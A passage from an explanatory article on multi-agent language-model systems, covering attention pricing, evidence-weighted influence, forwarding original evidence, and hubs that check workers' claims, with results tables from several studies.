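| **Werewolf, 6 agents** | 0% | 55% | 87% | 48% |
| **Werewolf, 16 agents** | 0% | 18% | 59% | 58% |
| **Debate, 8 agents** | 30% | 33% | 37% | 30% |

Pricing helped groups with narrow attention recover in HiddenBench and in small games of Werewolf, though the size of the gain varied considerably between runs. With one update per round, HiddenBench groups of 24 rose from 10% to 61% during a discussion. The gain in large games of Werewolf looks small, but these groups reached only 16% even when the hub made no false accusation, so pricing removed about as much harm as it could.

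When attention was already wide, pricing usually made groups less accurate, and in small games of Werewolf it nearly halved their accuracy. Letting agents read everyone worked better than pricing in most of these tests. Pricing is therefore most useful when agents can't read everyone, either because of cost or because long prompts confuse them, as they seem to confuse Llama-3.1-8B.

Equal shares of influence are wrong when one agent has much better evidence. Suppose C's estimate of when the website failed has a typical error of one minute, and A's and B's have typical errors of ten. With equal shares, the group's error variance is (1 + 100 + 100)/9 = 22.3, so its typical error is 4.7 minutes. The best weights give 98% to C and 1% to each of the others, which reduces the typical error to just under a minute.

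Liu and colleagues have a variant for such cases. The operator chooses a target share for each agent, μ, and the program adjusts prices until

μᵀC = μᵀ

where C is the matrix of the readers' weights. This is the equation that defines influence in the DeGroot model, so each agent's influence equals its target. To get there, the program counts each reader's attention in proportion to that reader's own target, then divides the total an agent receives by the agent's target. The group's answer is the average of the final opinions, weighted by μ.

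Liu and colleagues prove that targets proportional to evidence quality give the lowest possible error variance. But the operator has to know the agents' error variances to set these targets. The gains in the table come from the version with equal shares. Estimating the variances from past questions would reintroduce the weaknesses of trust scores.

### Passing on the original evidence

If agents can see the evidence, they don't need to infer its quality from its holder's record. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compared several ways of sending a HiddenBench agent a fact that it lacked:

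| What the agent received | Change in accuracy, compared with the original sentence |
|---|---|
| **A language model's paraphrase of the original** | 0 to −2 points |
| **The sentence in which a peer restated the fact** | −35 to −51 |
| **Claims a language model extracted from peers' messages** | −23 to −58 |

A paraphrase did almost as well as the original wording. Peers' restatements caused trouble because some added a verdict, turned a hazard into its opposite or attached the fact to a different option. Between 59% and 73% of the restatements came from agents that were backing a wrong answer at the time. Extracting claims from the messages didn't help because the extracting model was never given the original sentences and kept the senders' inferences.

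C should therefore forward the log line itself, with its timestamp, and give its own conclusion separately. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that stored evidence keep its source, version and uncertainty through every summary. Without these details, a summary can turn "not checked" into "verified".

Designers can also add a missing link between agents in an existing system. For each question, the method described in *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) looks for an agent that has web evidence another agent lacks. It adds one link between them and sends the evidence instead of the first agent's answer. It keeps the group's original answer unless a comparison of the runs with and without the link favours the new one, which limits the damage when the added evidence misleads the group.

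Agents don't always use the evidence they have. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified failures in records of agents' work and found 1,430 records with mistakes in handling evidence or tools. In 715 of them, agents failed to find the evidence they needed or connected it to the wrong question or step. In 567, they relied on weak or invented support.

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) reran all 11,007 calls that agents had made to a chemistry simulator to find out where their wrong answers came from. The agents often never opened the simulator's reports, which ran to as many as 846,800 characters. Putting a short extract directly in the prompt would avoid this problem.

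Sending an agent everything can also hurt its performance. *E-mem* (2026) describes a memory system in which helper agents extract facts from long passages for a main agent. Without the helpers, the main agent had to read the raw passages itself, and its performance dropped sharply. This is consistent with the HiddenBench result if the usefulness of extraction depends on the text the extracting agent reads. The helpers in E-mem read the original passages, whereas the extracting model in HiddenBench read only what other agents had said about the facts.

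### Checking claims

A hub can also reduce errors if it reads the other agents' work and checks it. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple model. Suppose n workers each handle a separate part of a task and make an error with probability p, and one uncorrected error spoils the result. If the hub catches a share d of the errors, the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

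With five workers and an error rate of 10% each, the result is wrong 41% of the time if nobody checks and 10% of the time if the hub catches four errors in five. The model assumes the workers' errors are independent and leaves out errors the hub introduces, such as a wrong guess in its first message.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of checking in 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. The tasks included web research, financial analysis and software repair, and the models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

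| | Single agent | Independent agents | All-to-all debate | Hub that checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks completed** | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% |
| **Error amplification** | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| **Rate of omitted context** | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| **Rate of logical contradictions** | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| **Average turns** | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 |

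Kim and colleagues estimated the amplification figures in the paper's introduction, for independent groups and for groups with a hub, from the extra work that coordination failures caused. The figure for independent groups therefore doesn't mean that they made 17 times as many mistakes. They failed on 63% of tasks, 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed on 53%. Groups with a checking hub failed about as often as single agents. Once the researchers accounted for measures such as efficiency, the amplification figure no longer predicted performance.

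The independent groups were also unusually weak, because a program joined their outputs without a vote or any comparison. Their poor results are therefore evidence against leaving answers uncompared, not against having agents answer independently first. Groups using all-to-all debate completed about as many tasks as those with a hub, so the benefit seems to come from checking rather than from having a centre.

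Checking helped most where the work divided naturally and the results were easy to compare. In financial analysis, groups with a hub completed 63% of tasks, compared with 35% for single agents. In a planning game where each step depended on the one before, groups with a hub completed 28%, compared with 57% for single agents, because the groups used their budget on messages about steps that one agent could have taken without discussion.

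The hub doesn't have to be the most capable agent. On web research tasks, groups with strong workers and a weak hub did better than groups with weak workers and a strong hub, for all three companies' models. Han and colleagues found that accuracy depended heavily on the hub's competence, but their outer agents only judged claims, whereas the workers in the web research tasks had to find the evidence.

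The hub also needs evidence to check conclusions against. In the website example, a lead that reads only the workers' conclusions sees three answers that match its own summary and has no reason to doubt them. If it also receives the log line from C and the first error time from the network provider's status page, it can compare the two times and see that the database stopped first.
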